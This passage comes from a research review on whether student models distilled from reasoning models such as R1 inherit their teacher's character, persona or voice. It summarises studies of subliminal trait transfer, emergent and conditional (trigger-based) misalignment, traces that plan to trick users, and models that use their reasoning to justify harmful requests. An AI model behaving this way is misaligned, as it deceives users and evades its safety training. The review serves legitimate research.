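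*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much a teacher and student must have in common for a preference to pass between them. The study used small base models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and counted the students whose preference for an animal exceeded that of every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
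|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student don't strictly need to start from the same model, but the effect is far larger when they do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the same gap in bigger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in only a few percent.

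Whether these preferences transfer can also depend on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect appears with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, but disappears when training updates all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training in Pythia, so the result may not hold for every model.

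Whether a trait shows also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' settings, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%. A trait that doesn't show may still be present. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a trait through ten generations of Qwen students. Without the default system prompt, the last generation never expressed the trait, but its activations still leaned in the trait's direction on every test prompt.

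### Why subliminal learning cuts both ways

Subliminal learning complicates the register view because it shows that harmless-looking text can change a model's preferences. Even traces that contain only sound mathematics could therefore change a student's character.

This result is also hard for the persona view to explain, since no reader could infer a love of cats from "412, 533, 654". A defender of that view could reply that the numbers can still carry this information for the network. If the network would write slightly different numbers as a cat-loving character than as its usual Assistant, training on each sequence would make that character slightly more likely, but only in a network with the same associations. This would explain why it matters so much that teacher and student start from the same model. It would also mean that a student can inherit the trait without the teacher's voice.

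A teacher's reasoning style passes easily to students from other model families, while hidden traits mostly do not. The models distilled from R1 belong to other families, so subliminal signals should reach them only weakly, but they still picked up its habit of writing "Wait". Hidden transfer is a greater risk in self-distillation, where the teacher and student share a base model.

Ordinary language may transmit traits between model families better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed from one family to another through filtered prose. Values can also spread through task data that contains no explicit opinion questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), teachers trained to agree with different demographic groups labelled such data. In every combination tested, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as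 their teachers'.

How much a student inherits still depends on the pairing of teacher and student. In *Imprinting* (2026), all three students of Qwen3-32B teachers shifted in the same direction as their teacher, towards either more or less willingness to accept harm. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B came out much the same whichever version of the Mistral teacher it learned from.

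When a student inherits both its teacher's voice and one of its traits, the trait may not have come from the voice. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compares filtered records of agents at work, some from a teacher with an unsafe habit and some from its base model. The styles were so different that a simple word count separated the two sets perfectly. The unsafe teacher's plans were 9 to 14 words long and always opened with a command, while the base model's were about 65 words long. Students trained on the unsafe teacher's records became less safe, even though the actions left in those records were the less consequential ones and copying them should have made the students more cautious.

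### Training on harmful or misleading material

Harmful training data can change a model's character much more visibly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the earlier finding about insecure code to deliberately wrong answers in eight other fields. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field, even mathematics, made it *misaligned* on unrelated questions, meaning that it behaved harmfully or deceptively. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

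In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful behaviour with the traces switched off, then switched the traces back on and examined both traces and answers. The models had become broadly misaligned, and their traces included open plans to trick the user as well as harmless-sounding excuses for dangerous advice. Training on answers alone had changed the traces. Distillation raises the opposite question of whether training on traces changes the answers.

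Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to distillation in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made a model misaligned on one narrow task and used it to teach a copy of the original model on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned even in on-policy distillation, where it trains only on text it wrote itself, so copying the teacher's text can't explain this result. The effect was stronger than with ordinary training on the teacher's text. The choice of teacher determined where the misalignment appeared. How much was transmitted depended on the prompts, and mathematics problems transmitted less.

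A change in character can also stay hidden until something in the prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

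In another experiment, researchers trained models to tell obvious lies under a prompt that made lying acceptable. The models later behaved well on standard questions but badly under prompts that resembled the training prompt. Adding reasoning traces to the training data made the bad behavior less common but didn't eliminate it. A distilled student could likewise keep its old character on everyday questions but lose it on questions that resemble its training problems.

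### R1's students before and after

Comparisons of R1's students with their earlier versions don't show them simply taking on R1's character. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) covers all six students DeepSeek released. The rates for R1 in the table come from *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

| Response to risky questions | Base models | R1's students | R1 |
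|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, first measure | 60.65% | 59.36% | 67.60% |
| Refusals, second measure | 55.58% | 50.65% | 67.17% |
| Harmful answers | 5.58% | 3.13% | 0% |

The students refused slightly less often than their base models, which took them further from R1, but they also gave fewer harmful answers, which brought them closer to it. (The two papers appear to use the same test, because combining the refusal rates for R1 and its students gives the overall averages in the paper on the students.)

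*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also reports mixed results for distilled reasoning models. Under benign prompts, they agreed with stereotypes 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for ordinary chat models. Toxic output rose only from 17.72% to 20.28%, and protection of private information improved.

Refusals can fall for reasons other than the teacher's character. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that became more compliant after training on harmless reasoning problems and then used their traces to justify answering harmful requests. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely fixed this. The models may have lost some of their earlier safety training, as often happens in fine-tuning.

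*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers better evidence that students inherit something specific to R1. On some prompts, whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refuses depends on the first sentence of its trace, and openings with similar meanings lead to consistently different outcomes. The same patterns appear in R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Students from two model families therefore seem to have inherited a link between particular wording and behaviour. Such a link is more than a matter of style, though it falls short of a temperament.

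*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of temperament. It compared two chat models with versions fine-tuned on R1's mathematics and science traces. A language model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated each tested model's internal confidence from its token probabilities and activations.

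| Model and test | Decisiveness before | Decisiveness after | Internal confidence before | Internal confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The students sounded much less sure, but this measure of confidence hardly changed, roughly as expected under the register view. However, a second measure, based only on token probabilities, rose for Llama and fell for Qwen. Both measures depend heavily on how predictable the text is, which isn't the same as how strongly the model favours its answer.

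Training on R1's traces doesn't always make a model sound more worried. Qwen3-8B already reasons hesitantly. DeepSeek trained a student from the same base on R1-0528's traces, and that student sounds more decisive than both Qwen3-8B and R1. The effect on hedging seems to depend on what the student is compared with, which would be odd if R1's traces simply instilled an anxious character.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares the confidence estimates of six reasoning models, including a Qwen student of R1, with those of non-reasoning counterparts. Each model solved a problem, reasoned about how sure it was, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models' estimates generally matched their accuracy better. Their behaviour did change, but the tool view explains this at least as well as a change of character does, because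 the models could check their work before choosing a level.

### Models that name the wrong maker

A student that took on its teacher's whole persona might also take on the teacher's name. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another developer as their maker at least once. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic. These add up to more than 11 because some models named different makers depending on the prompt, which looks more like confusion than a stable identity.

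*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) considers three explanations for why a model might identify itself as another company's: its developer built directly on the other model, its developer copied the other model, or the model made the claim up. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out that ordinary web data could also be the source, and describes a model that refused to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude. Phi-4 didn't have the highest score on that paper's identity test, even though its developers deliberately trained it on GPT's output. How much a model learned from another is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will use the other's name.

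R1's students are also a bad test case, because DeepSeek listed "self-cognition" among the general topics in their training data. A Qwen student that calls itself DeepSeek-R1 could have learned the name from an explicit statement. A fair test would remove every mention of a model or company from the traces, train a student on the rest and ask the student who made it, but none of these studies does this.

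### Changing only the manner

No published study appears to have changed the style of reasoning traces while keeping every step the same, and then tested the student's character. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It used GPT-4o-mini to edit worked solutions to school mathematics problems in two ways. One version added overconfidence, vague justifications and shortcuts. The control version removed these faults, along with hedging. Both versions kept the final answers and were of similar length.

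The researchers trained eight models on each version and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. On average, compliance rose by about 15 percentage points after training on the careless solutions and about 2 points after training on the clean ones. Seven of the eight models did worse with the careless version. For Qwen3-4B, compliance rose by 22 points with the careless solutions and fell by 6 with the clean ones.

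This is the best evidence so far that the way a mathematics solution is written can affect how a model behaves elsewhere, and it supports the persona view. But skipping a check changes the reasoning as well as its tone. The researchers' categories also mix carelessness with doubt. In one example, their automatic judge flagged a trace for misbehaviour partly because it contained "But wait, he took some rest", a typical R1 sentence that led to the right answer.

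Yan and colleagues checked whether simple features of the writing could explain the result. They divided the solutions by length, sentence complexity and density of connecting words, and retrained on each group. The gap between careless and clean versions stayed between 21 and 29 points. But sorting solutions this way doesn't separate tone from reasoning, because every careless solution still contains careless steps.

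A cleaner experiment would start with correct R1 traces and rewrite each one in an anxious, a calm and a brash manner. All three versions would contain the same calculations and checks in the same order, at about the same length. A calm trace would still recompute a sum, but without "Wait" or "I'm not sure". One model, from a different family than the students, should do all the rewriting, so that any hidden signals from that model are weak and the same in every version. Human readers would check that the versions differ only in manner.

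The researchers would then train copies of the same base model on each version and examine only their answers. They could ask each student for advice on a risky decision and for a description of itself, criticize it unfairly, and give it harmful requests. The three students should answer alike if the register view is right, but if the persona view is right, the anxious student should give more hesitant advice and the brash one should be readier to take risks. The researchers could also train more copies on the same text without the tags around the trace, to test whether the tags keep the trace's manner out of the answers.

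The size of any spread could matter as much as its existence. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained personas into models in one domain and measured how often they appeared in others. The two rates approximately followed

z(rate in other domains) = a + b × z(rate in the trained domain)

where z is the same function as in the planted-error test. Qwen and Llama models fell on roughly the same line. For trace voice, the trained domain would be the trace and the other domain the answer. A register should give a slope b near zero, with the anxious manner common in traces and no more frequent in answers as it increases. A clearly positive slope would mean that students with more anxious traces also gave more anxious answers.

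## Whether the trace and the answer belong to one character

A student's traces can sound anxious while its answers sound calm. People can show the same contrast, as a doctor may mutter over a scan and then speak confidently to the patient. The contrast is harder to interpret in a language model, because the network can simulate many characters and could switch between them at the tag that ends the trace.

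### Two channels in one turn

A shared author label doesn't settle whether the trace and the answer belong to one character. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format that labels every message with its author, such as the user or the assistant, and with a *channel* that indicates who should see it. The trace goes in the "analysis" channel and the answer in the "final" channel, and both are labeled "assistant". But that label only means that it's the model's turn. If a user requests a pirate's speech, the pirate's words are also labeled "assistant".

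Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that only the markers around the trace are special tokens, while the trace itself is ordinary text like the answer. Where models put their reasoning is a learned convention. Ronacher mentions older models that wrote their thoughts into terminal commands when thinking was switched off.

OpenAI treats the trace and the answer differently, which could let their styles diverge. It put no direct optimisation pressure on the traces, so that developers could monitor them for misbehaviour, and it warns that they may contain language inconsistent with its safety policies. It also tells developers to remove earlier traces from a conversation, so when the model writes its next reply, it can imitate the tone of its earlier answers but not of its earlier traces.

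### Counting voices in a trace

If a trace contains several characters, it can't belong to the Assistant alone. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models solve problems by simulating a discussion between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied expressions of doubt.)

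Researchers collected traces from R1-0528 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems, along with step-by-step reasoning from ordinary chat models. They used a language model to count signs of conversation, such as a question that the trace then answers. After controlling for problem and trace length, the share of traces containing such an exchange was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. The gap between QwQ-32B and its chat counterpart was 45.9 points.

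To measure personality, the judge decided how many perspectives each trace contained, assigned every word to one of them, and filled in a ten-item questionnaire for each. The questionnaire covers the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The researchers defined diversity as the standard deviation of a trait's scores across the perspectives in a trace. R1's traces were more diverse than DeepSeek-V3's on every trait except conscientiousness, with the largest difference in neuroticism.

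In one task, R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives in its trace. One was an outgoing "creative ideator" who proposed new wordings, and another was a worried, disagreeable checker who objected, "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". The judge found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

These scores depend heavily on definitions. The judge's instructions give "Wait, that can't be right..." as an example of a conflict between perspectives and count expressing uncertainty as a negative emotional role, so R1's usual style of reasoning scores as conversation almost by definition. *DialogueReason* (2025) explicitly takes a similar approach, suggesting that a "Wait..." in a monologue can be attributed to a "reflection agent". By that rule, R1's trace on the juggler puzzle is a conversation, although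 one person working alone could have written it.

Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and in debates with two speakers it attributed 82% of the words to the right person. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether the judge would mistake one person who keeps changing their mind for several people. Recordings of individuals thinking aloud would be a better control.

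The personality scores have less support than the speaker counts. The test checked expertise against the debaters' biographies but had no similar check for personality. If the judge infers low agreeableness from objections and neuroticism from worry, its scores mostly restate the markers in psychological terms.

### Does the conversation help?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversation improves reasoning, using R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. They picked a feature in its activations that responds to words like "Oh!", mainly in conversational text, and strengthened it while the student played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

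Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and increased all four kinds of conversational behaviour the researchers had defined. Suppressing it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the student's usual accuracy didn't depend much on the feature.

The gain is surprising because Troitskii and colleagues steered features linked to "wait" in the same student and got longer responses without better accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference. Trying another combination helps in Countdown, where the unsteered student failed almost three-quarters of the time. The student already solved most of the problems in Troitskii and colleagues' experiment before steering.

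In the controls, steering a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than steering a random non-conversational one, which also suggests that conversation in general isn't what helped. Most of the gain came from the feature for surprise, perhaps because "Oh!" leads the student to abandon one attempt and begin another. This explanation would fit the tool view without requiring more than one character.

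In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of small base models on dialogues between invented personas and others on monologues that solved the same problems. They then trained the models on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

| Model and stage of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
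| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Qwen's accuracy later rose above the early reading of 28%, and the two Qwen versions ended up with almost the same score. Only the Llama model trained on monologues levelled off, at about 18%.

The dialogues and monologues differ in more than the number of speakers. The published example of a monologue moves straight from the greatest common divisor of two numbers to the possible pairs of factors, with no doubts or failed attempts. The dialogues could have helped because they contained second thoughts, regardless of how many speakers they had. A fairer control would be a monologue in which the speaker makes mistakes and backtracks.

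Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen without either kind of fine-tuning. They report that by step 120 the traces contained two personas that recognised themselves as a group by writing "we". The word is weak evidence of a group, because mathematicians writing alone also use "we", and R1-Zero often did too.

The paper explicitly takes no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. The second possibility is compatible with a single Assistant that argues with itself.

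### Following personas through the activations

Examining a model's activations could avoid some of the problems with judging its text. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* tracks eight personas, based on Schoenfeld's stages of problem-solving, in the activations of four models, including R1's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. The personas include an Interpreter who restates the problem, an Explorer who tries ideas, a Verifier who checks them and an Arbiter who commits to an answer.

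For each persona, the researchers prompted a model to act that way, then prompted it not to, and subtracted the average activations. This gives a direction v. They then measured how far the activations a at each token t point in that direction:

sₜ = (v · aₜ) / ‖v‖

The eight resulting curves make up the *polylogue*. On average, the Interpreter dominates the start of a response, the Explorer and Solver are active in the middle, and the Arbiter dominates the end.

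A sequence like this is what one would expect from a single person solving a problem, since anyone has to read the question before answering it. These personas are jobs more than characters, and the directions for them overlap a lot. The researchers estimated the number of independent directions with

effective rank = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

where the σᵢ measure how far the eight vectors spread along each independent direction. The result would be 8 if the personas were equally distinct and 1 if they were all the same. For R1's student it was 2.83.

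The directions also matched the text poorly. Another model labelled each paragraph with a persona, and the researchers checked how high that persona ranked in the activations, on a scale where 1 means it always came first. R1's student scored 0.51, but ranking the personas by how common they were gave 0.50. The directions helped predict whether an answer would be correct, though not clearly better than random directions did. The researchers say that "polylogue" doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

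In the student, the strongest predictor of a wrong answer was activity at the last token in the direction of the Monitor, who tracks progress and notices confusion. This pattern resembles unresolved doubt, but it could partly be an artifact. The researchers limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so a trace that reached the limit would end mid-check and count as wrong.

### Measuring the Assistant

Whether the trace belongs to the Assistant in particular is easier to test with a measure of how Assistant-like a text is. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one for three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and again as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

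axis = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean activation across roles)

Researchers can place any response on this axis by measuring how far its activations point along it. Consultants and reviewers fall near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards near the other. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, notes that pretrained models already have a similar axis, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. This supports the idea that the Assistant draws on characters learned in pretraining.

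Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Models also drifted in that direction on their own when simulated users confided in them or pressed them about their inner lives, but stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding.

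None of this involved traces, because two of the models weren't trained to reason and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the axis inside a trace since.

Such a measurement would need a good control. Traits at the far end of the axis include "dramatic", and flippant characters are also unlike the Assistant, so an informal trace might score low even if the Assistant were writing it. Llama 3.3 70B would be a convenient place to start, since DeepSeek trained its largest student from the chat version of that model. With positions on the axis, a researcher could calculate

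(student's trace − student's answer) − (Llama thinking aloud − Llama's answer)

The second bracket estimates how much thinking aloud moves a model along the axis when its character hasn't changed. A result near zero would suggest that the student's trace moves away from the Assistant no more than ordinary thinking aloud does.

Even then, the axis might represent something different inside a trace. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes how the internal direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona a model adopts. Directions found in the Assistant's answers may therefore work less well if a different persona is writing the trace.

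Existing comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models don't help much. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations for drift from the Assistant's usual manner in long coding sessions. Some models of each kind drifted strongly, and others barely drifted. But the models were continuing sessions that Claude had written, so they may have been copying its style.

### What passes between the trace and the answer

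The answer depends on what the trace contains. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes questions for which R1 and two Qwen models almost always mentioned a particular item. After the researchers inserted hints into the trace to steer the models away from that item, the Qwen models mentioned it less than 15% of the time. R1 changed less, mentioning it about 26% of the time after extreme hints and 44% after plausible ones. This shows that information passes from the trace to the answer, but not that both belong to one character, since the same thing would happen if one character were acting on another's notes.

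Evidence is mixed on whether character passes between the trace and the answer. When Chua and colleagues trained models on harmful answers, the change in character spread to the models' traces.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports something closer to a split between trace and answer. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data with different shares of harmful examples. When the models answered without a trace, the version trained on 75% harmful data and the version trained on none differed by 21 percentage points on a measure of self-interest. After only 256 tokens of reasoning, they differed by 5 points.

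One explanation is that the trace kept more of the old character and pulled the answer back towards it. But reasoning also made the harmless version behave better, raising its aligned answers from 84% to 97%. All the models were then near the top of the scale, which left less room for a difference to show. When 100% of the data was harmful, the same amount of reasoning removed only about half of the change in self-interest.

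### Giving the model another character

Another way to test the link is to change the character and see whether the trace changes too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, say that reasoning models playing fictional roles tend to drop the role in their traces and reason in a formal, analytical style. They trained Llama-3-8B on traces written from the character's point of view and compared it with a model trained on ordinary traces. The table gives the scores on a role-playing benchmark.

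| Version of the model | Consistent behaviour | Average across 13 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 3.21 | 3.19 |
| Trained on ordinary traces | 3.91 | 3.57 |
| The same, with its trace suppressed | 3.88 | 3.49 |
| The same, with its trace prolonged by phrases like "wait" | 2.61 | 3.05 |
| Trained on traces in character | 4.06 | 3.69 |

Suppressing the trace had little effect on how well the replies stayed in character, so the student mostly didn't need to think first to portray the character. Prolonging the trace did much more harm. The extra deliberation may have made the model drop its role, but forcing it to continue after it had finished could also have disrupted it in other ways. The benchmark rates the character's replies, so it doesn't show how often the traces were in character.

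*Echoing* (2025), which studies AI agents that lose their assigned roles while talking to each other, reports that the agents' reasoning traces rarely included reminders like "As a customer agent, I should focus on...". This could mean that the role has little influence on the trace, though people don't usually remind themselves who they are either.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found that models follow style instructions less well in their traces than in their answers. Compliance also varies between models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers gave gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model the same fine-tuning, then instructed both to reason in English. The gpt-oss model complied 95% of the time and the Qwen model never did, a difference the researchers can't explain. If a model can't change the language of its trace on request, its failure to sound like a pirate there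 is weak evidence about whether the trace and the answer belong to one character.

Training changes a character more thoroughly than a prompt does. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained 11 personas into three small chat models. The personas included a calm, "nonchalant" assistant and a "remorseful" one that apologises too much and constantly seeks reassurance. To measure the result, they had a model choose between two traits without saying which, had a judge infer the choice from the reply, and ranked about 150 traits over many such choices. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the training had given different models much the same character.

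None of the three models writes a reasoning trace by default, but the method would suit a model distilled from R1. Researchers could train only its answers to have the nonchalant persona, then check whether its traces also became calmer. If "Wait" still appeared as often in the traces, and the text around it was just as worried, the style of the traces would seem to be separate from the character in the answers. Training another copy to be remorseful would show whether character training affects the traces at all.

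### Students with a borrowed trace

A distilled student might keep the style of its earlier chat training in its answers while its traces sound like its teacher's. This is less plausible for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which started from a base model and so had no chat style to keep. Distillation also normally includes the teacher's answers, so the student can learn the style of both the trace and the answer from the teacher.

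A student that was already a chat model has an established way of answering. Most of its distillation training would affect the trace, since R1's answers can be as short as the single sentence in the juggler example. If the student would have written a similar sentence anyway, the loss on it is small, and training would do little to change how the student answers.

Models can learn different registers for the trace and the answer. The models that reasoned in Classical Chinese still gave short, direct answers. But the separation can fail, as Mistral found when its chat model started producing internal monologue.

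Most measurements of student models cover the trace or the answer alone, or the influence of one on the other. Gani and colleagues scored how decisive the reasoning steps sounded. Work on refusals found that the opening sentence of a student's trace can determine whether it refuses, so a borrowed trace can affect its answers. But none of these studies applied the same personality test to a student's trace and its answer, so the observation that the two sound different comes from reading them.

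A test of whether a student's trace and answer belong to one character should include the teacher. R1's traces also contain long stretches of hesitation followed by plain answers, so a student with anxious traces and calm answers may have copied both from R1.
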